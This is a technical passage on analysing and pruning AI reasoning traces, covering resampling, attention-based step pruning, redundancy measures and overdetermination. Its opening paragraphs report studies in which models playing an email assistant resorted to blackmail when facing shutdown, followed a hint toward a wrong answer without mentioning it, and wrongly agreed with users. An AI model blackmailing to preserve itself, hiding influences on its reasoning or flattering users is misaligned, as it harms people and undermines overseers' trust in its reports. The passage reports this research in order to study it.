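Resampling can also miss a sentence's effect, because the model may write the lost idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. They tested four models in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair, and the models sometimes resorted to blackmail.

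With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important to that decision. When Macar and colleagues counted only traces from which a sentence's idea had disappeared completely, plans seemed more important than other types. Statements about self-preservation were easy to eliminate and had almost no effect, with a KL divergence of about 0.001–0.003.

Calculations in the mathematics traces may score low partly because the model can redo them. If the model needs a product and we remove the sentence that computes it, the model may compute it in the next sentence. The low score then shows that the trace would have reached the same answer without that sentence, even though the model still needed the calculation. Plans may score higher partly because replacing one is more likely to change the model's approach.

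Some influences are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied growing portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint had evidently influenced many steps slightly, so a search for one decisive sentence would have missed most of its effect.

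*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that importance was more concentrated when models wrongly agreed with a user. In 87% of these traces, at least one sentence met the paper's threshold for high importance, most often in the first 5–15% of the trace. Only 13% of correct traces had such a sentence, because several steps usually supported the same conclusion and no single one was essential.

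## Finding redundant steps in long reasoning traces

When several steps support the same conclusion, a model may not need all of them. Dropping the unneeded steps would reduce the compute required to produce long traces, and anyone who reads a trace as a procedure has to know which steps contributed to the answer. In Neural Programmer, readers can identify unused steps from the definitions of the operations. Reasoning traces have no such definitions, so many researchers score each step by how much attention it receives when the model stops reasoning or writes its answer, then delete the lowest-scoring steps.

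A step here is a short passage of the trace. Researchers usually start a new step at a paragraph break or at a word such as "Wait" or "Therefore".

### Pruning while the model writes

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, examined which parts of a trace the end-of-thinking token attends to. It attended mostly to passages that begin a line of reasoning or sum up a conclusion, while whole stretches of other text received little weight. They built a pruning method on this observation. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it runs every 200 tokens:

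1. Insert a short prompt telling the model that time is up and that it should summarise, followed by the end-of-thinking token.
2. Record the attention weight from that token to every earlier token of the trace, in each layer and head.
3. Split the trace into steps. In each layer, average the weights over a step's tokens and over all heads.
4. Delete a fixed number of tokens from the cache, which holds the keys and values that later tokens attend to. Start with the lowest-scoring step.
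5. Remove the inserted prompt and let the model continue.

Suppose the method has to delete 40 tokens, and the two lowest-scoring steps have 30 and 50 tokens. It deletes all of the first step and the ten least-attended tokens of the second. Each layer has its own ranking, so the method can remove a step from one layer but keep it in another.

| Test | Accuracy, full cache | Accuracy, pruned | Cache length, full | Cache length, pruned |
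|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 3,397 | 2,926 |
| Minerva | 59.9% | 60.5% | 3,391 | 3,471 |
| GaoKao | 65.8% | 67.1% | 3,845 | 4,219 |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 5,004 | 4,488 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 7,060 | 6,841 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 7,133 | 6,905 |
| Average | 57.9% | 63.4% | 4,971 | 4,808 |

The average cache shrank by only 3%. It grew on Minerva and GaoKao, so the model must have written longer traces there. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 52.6% to 55.9% on average, with almost no change in cache length.

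The large gains come from small tests. Of the 60 AIME problems across the two years, the model solved 18 with the full cache and 25 with pruning. When Choi and colleagues deleted random tokens instead, it solved 21. Some of the benefit may therefore come from deleting any tokens at all, and the evidence for choosing them by attention is a difference of four problems. Heavier pruning also lowered a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, from 42.6% to 40.2% with half the usual cache and to 36.0% with a quarter of it.

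Pruning a step from the cache does not erase everything the step contributed. Tokens written after the step have already attended to it, and their keys and values may retain some of its content.

### Ranking essential steps above redundant ones

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, measured how well individual heads separate essential steps from redundant ones. They took 300 mathematics questions that a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly always answered correctly, and picked one correct trace for each. Three language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled the steps, and Nie and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. A step's score for a given head is the attention it receives from the final solution, averaged over the step's tokens. The measure of success is step ranking accuracy:

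step ranking accuracy = pairs in which the essential step scores higher / all pairs of one essential and one redundant step

If two essential steps score 0.5 and 0.2, and two redundant steps score 0.3 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one essential and one redundant step. The head scores the essential step higher in three of them, for an accuracy of 75%. Random guessing would average 50%.

The best head reached 95% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Most heads reached 50% or less, and combining several good heads helped little. Averaging over all heads, as Choi and colleagues do within each layer, therefore mixes a few informative heads with many uninformative ones.

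A head with high ranking accuracy agrees with the labels, which depend on hindsight. The instructions for the labelling models stated that the final answer was correct, and defined a check as redundant if the reasoning it checked was already right and necessary if it uncovered an error. The result of the check was not yet available when the reasoning model wrote it.

Nie and colleagues also tested the best head by deleting reasoning steps, using the much harder problems of AIME 2024. They took traces that had led to correct answers, removed either the 30% of steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest, and had the model write its solution from the remaining steps. Removing high-scoring steps lowered pass@32, while removing low-scoring ones had little effect.

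Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right, so if a deletion cut the success rate per attempt on a problem from 90% to 10%, pass@32 would fall only from about 100% to 97%. This insensitivity makes the drop after removing high-scoring steps more convincing, but it also means that the small effect of removing low-scoring steps could hide considerable damage.

Nie and colleagues also used the heads in training, giving low-attention steps less credit when rewarding the smaller model for short, correct answers. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 61.8%, and its responses shrank from 8,005 tokens to 3,114. But training with a length penalty and no attention scores reached 62.2% with 4,046 tokens. Using the attention scores thus made responses about 23% shorter but no more accurate.

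### Comparing high, low and random deletions

In *CRISP*, Lan, Dai and Li (2026) compared deleting high-scoring and low-scoring steps, with random deletion as a control. They scored steps by the attention each received from the end-of-thinking token, summed over all layers and heads, and measured the perplexity of the final answer on GSM8K and MATH-500. Perplexity rose sharply when they deleted the steps with the most attention and only slightly when they deleted those with the least. Random deletion produced an increase between the two.

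This is good evidence that the scores carry information about what the answer depends on. It is weaker evidence about whether the answer would change, because a model's confidence can fall while its numerical answer stays the same.

Lan and colleagues then shortened whole traces and retrained models on them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its average accuracy (83.9%, against 83.6% before) while its traces shrank from 2,971 tokens to 1,235. Little of the shortening came from deleting steps. The method rewrote 57% of steps, merged 18% and kept 3% unchanged, which leaves about 21% for deletion. A stronger language model then repaired the shortened trace, using the original as a reference. Without that repair, accuracy on MATH-500 was 70.6% instead of 84.2%, which suggests that the selected material was not coherent on its own.

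### A learned score against raw attention

Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, removed steps to make wrong answers easier to detect. They first labelled 4,355 steps from Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2024 by hand. Of these, 27% were informative, 24% were irrelevant, and 49% repeated something that a later step stated more fully. Informative steps received an average attention of 0.0065 from the last token of the answer, compared with 0.0033 for repetitive steps and 0.0021 for irrelevant ones.

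These averages differ clearly, but the attention in a single trace also varies with the trace's length and structure. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a small network on many traces to place the internal vectors of high-attention steps close together and scatter those of low-attention steps. For a new trace, they deleted the 70% of steps that lay furthest from their neighbours. The table compares this with deleting the 70% that received the least attention, for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Each figure is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

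| Detector | Whole trace | Filtered by attention | Filtered by the learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained without labels | 68.6% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Probe trained with labels | 80.4% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Perplexity of the answer | 58.2% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| The model's stated certainty | 50.4% | 59.7% | 61.1% |

Raw attention helped every detector, and the learned score helped more. The network behind that score was trained on attention rankings, so its advantage suggests that attention is a noisy label that becomes more useful when pooled over many traces. A step's position alone does not explain the result. With the supervised probe, keeping only the last 30% of steps gave 77.5% and only the first 30% gave 68.4%, both worse than the whole trace.

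Deleting the 70% of steps with the most attention lowered the supervised probe's score to 57.2%. When Qwen3-8B answered mathematics questions again from traces passed through the learned filter, its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 81.4% from the full traces.

Fang and colleagues add up the attention over a step's tokens, while the other three groups average it, and this choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a five-token remark receives 0.01 per token and a 50-token calculation receives 0.002 per token. The remark ranks higher by average attention (0.01 versus 0.002), but the calculation ranks higher by total attention (0.10 versus 0.05).

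### Tests that ignore attention

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured redundancy without looking inside the model. They collected 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and cut each one after its first step, then after its second, and so on. Each time, they forced the model to stop reasoning and answer. If a trace has N steps and k is the smallest number of opening steps that yields the right answer, then

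redundancy = 1 − k / N

A 40-step trace that yields the right answer after eight steps has a redundancy of 80%. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of them, at least half of the traces needed only their first step to yield the right answer. Redundancy was lower on harder problems. For a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 73% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 46% on the hardest.

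These figures probably overstate how much of a trace is superfluous. The count starts at one step, so a problem the model could have answered with no trace gets the same score as one whose first step contains the solution. In one example, a 141-step trace about seating people in a circle, the first step only set up the calculation. The judge model still gave the right answer, so it must have done the rest itself. Taking the smallest successful k also counts lucky guesses as successes. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing right after each of the first ten steps would be right at least once 65% of the time.

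Zhai and colleagues then deleted single steps and left the rest of the trace in place. This turned a right answer into a wrong one in 80 of 8,507 deletions (0.9%) on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) on GSM8K. The highest rate for any model was 8.9%, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K was zero.

They also compared opening, middle, final and random portions of equal length from 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of a trace was always enough to recover the right answer, and for DeepSeek-R1 the final portion was enough at least 96% of the time. The opening portion had to contain at least half of the trace to recover the answer 75–85% of the time. Middle and random portions fell in between.

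The obvious reason is that a trace usually ends by stating its result, though the model may have needed all the earlier steps to reach it.

### Two steps that state the same result

Deleting one step at a time has a blind spot when a trace repeats itself. Suppose a factory packs 46 boxes of 387 screws and then removes 802 screws. The trace contains two calculations:

- Step A: 387 × 40 + 387 × 6 = 17,802.
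- Step B: as a check, 400 × 46 − 13 × 46 = 17,802.

The model then ends its trace and answers 17,802 − 802 = 17,000. We assume it can do this subtraction in one pass but can't multiply 387 by 46 without writing the steps down.

| Steps left in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 17,000 |
| B only | 17,000 |
| A only | 17,000 |
| Neither | wrong |

If either of two steps, A or B, is enough to produce the answer, deleting only one changes nothing. The single-deletion test therefore marks both as dispensable, even though deleting both changes the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Backup attention heads create the same problem for ablation.

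Attention weights don't show whether a step is redundant, because they reflect which copy of a result the model used, not which copies it could have used. Suppose steps A and B contain the same product, and the answer attends to B with a weight of 0.30 and to A with a weight of 0.02. A looks redundant and B looks essential, but if B is removed, its weight moves to the remaining steps, and the model can read the product from A.

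If a trace stated every result twice, deleting one step at a time would reveal no necessary steps, even though the answer needed half of them. Real traces are close to this, since Fang and colleagues labelled 49% of steps as repetitive. The low rates that Zhai and colleagues found therefore support the claim that almost any single step can be deleted, but not the claim that 90% of the steps can be deleted together.

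Testing every combination is infeasible because a 40-step trace has 780 pairs of steps and about a trillion subsets. A practical alternative is to delete steps one at a time without restoring them. In the example, deleting A first does no harm, but B then becomes necessary. Starting with B would leave A instead, so the order determines which copy remains. *ThoughtFold* (2026) uses attention to set that order and accepts a deletion only if the answer stays correct.

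*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looks for a small set of steps that is enough by itself to produce the right answer in at least four of five attempts. The model must also assign the set a fairly high probability, which excludes fragments that no model would write, such as a bare result with nothing before it.

Repetition is also a poor sign that the model has finished. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended in the same number. This shortened the traces by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before it does the final calculation.

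### Needed by the answer, the route or the reader

"Redundant" can mean that the answer doesn't need the step's text, that the model didn't need the step to find its route, or that a reader can do without it. These come apart even in ordinary cases:

| Step | Answer needs the text | Model needed it for its route | Reader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only statement of a product used in the final sum | yes | yes | yes |
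| A failed attempt that made the model change its method | no | yes | usually not |
| A check that finds no error | no | perhaps | yes, to trust the result |
| A second, identical statement of a result | no | no | no |

It is easiest to test whether the answer needs a step's text, by deleting the step and any copies of it. Low attention to the step from the end of the trace only hints that it is redundant, because later steps may already have absorbed its content, or a small attention weight may multiply a large value vector. Lan and colleagues found that in deep layers, the final answer attends mainly to the end-of-thinking token and only weakly to the steps. They take this to mean that the token has gathered up the reasoning. If so, a step can be vital and still receive almost no direct attention from the answer. The attention map alone can't confirm this interpretation, because an attention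 sink would look much the same.

Resampling can show whether the model needed a step for its route. Deleting the step from a finished trace can't, because everything it led to is still there. By the resampling test, the proposal to convert 66666 to decimal was the most important sentence in its trace. But once a later sentence gave the number of bits, the answer presumably no longer depended on the proposal, so a low attention score at that point would not have been surprising. Similarly, exploration on hard questions can look redundant and still contribute to the solution, which is why Nie and colleagues restricted their labels to easy ones. Pruning during generation, as Choi and colleagues do, affects the later route, but it can't show what would have happened if the model had never written the step.

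Checks are the hardest case. Zhai and colleagues argue that models write too many of them because training rewards correct answers regardless of length. In their model of reasoning, each attempt at progress succeeds with probability p, and a right answer requires K successes. They claim to prove that no strategy with a finite average length is optimal. But a model that could tell when it had K successes could stop there, after K/p attempts on average (six if K = 3 and p = 0.5), and always be right. The proof doesn't cover this strategy because it assumes that the number of attempts doesn't depend on whether they succeed. The conclusion holds only for a model that cannot tell whether it has succeeded, and for such a model another attempt is useful because it raises the chance of a right answer.

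To find out what a reader needs, Zhai and colleagues gave the shortened traces to GPT-4o-mini, a model without reasoning training. The table shows the redundancy measured with each model's own answers and with GPT-4o-mini's:

| Model | GSM8K, own | GSM8K, reader | MATH-500, own | MATH-500, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
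| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

The reader needed more of the trace every time, and far more for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also be better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini and so need less help from any trace. Either way, Qwen3's attention weights reflect what Qwen3 uses, and another reader may depend on a passage that Qwen3 can ignore.

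A reader needs more of a trace to check an answer than to learn it. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the steps needed for checking. It turns a trace into a graph of dependent steps and looks for the shortest path that GPT-5 judges sufficient to support the answer. Across 21 models and 896 questions, the share of steps outside that path ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max.

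The comparison between models is not very reliable because their steps differ so much in length. A step averaged about 29 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and 384 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because some providers release only a summary of the trace. The method also skips any check that confirms an earlier step. That is reasonable for a reader who trusts the remaining steps, but an auditor might want to see whether the model checked its work.
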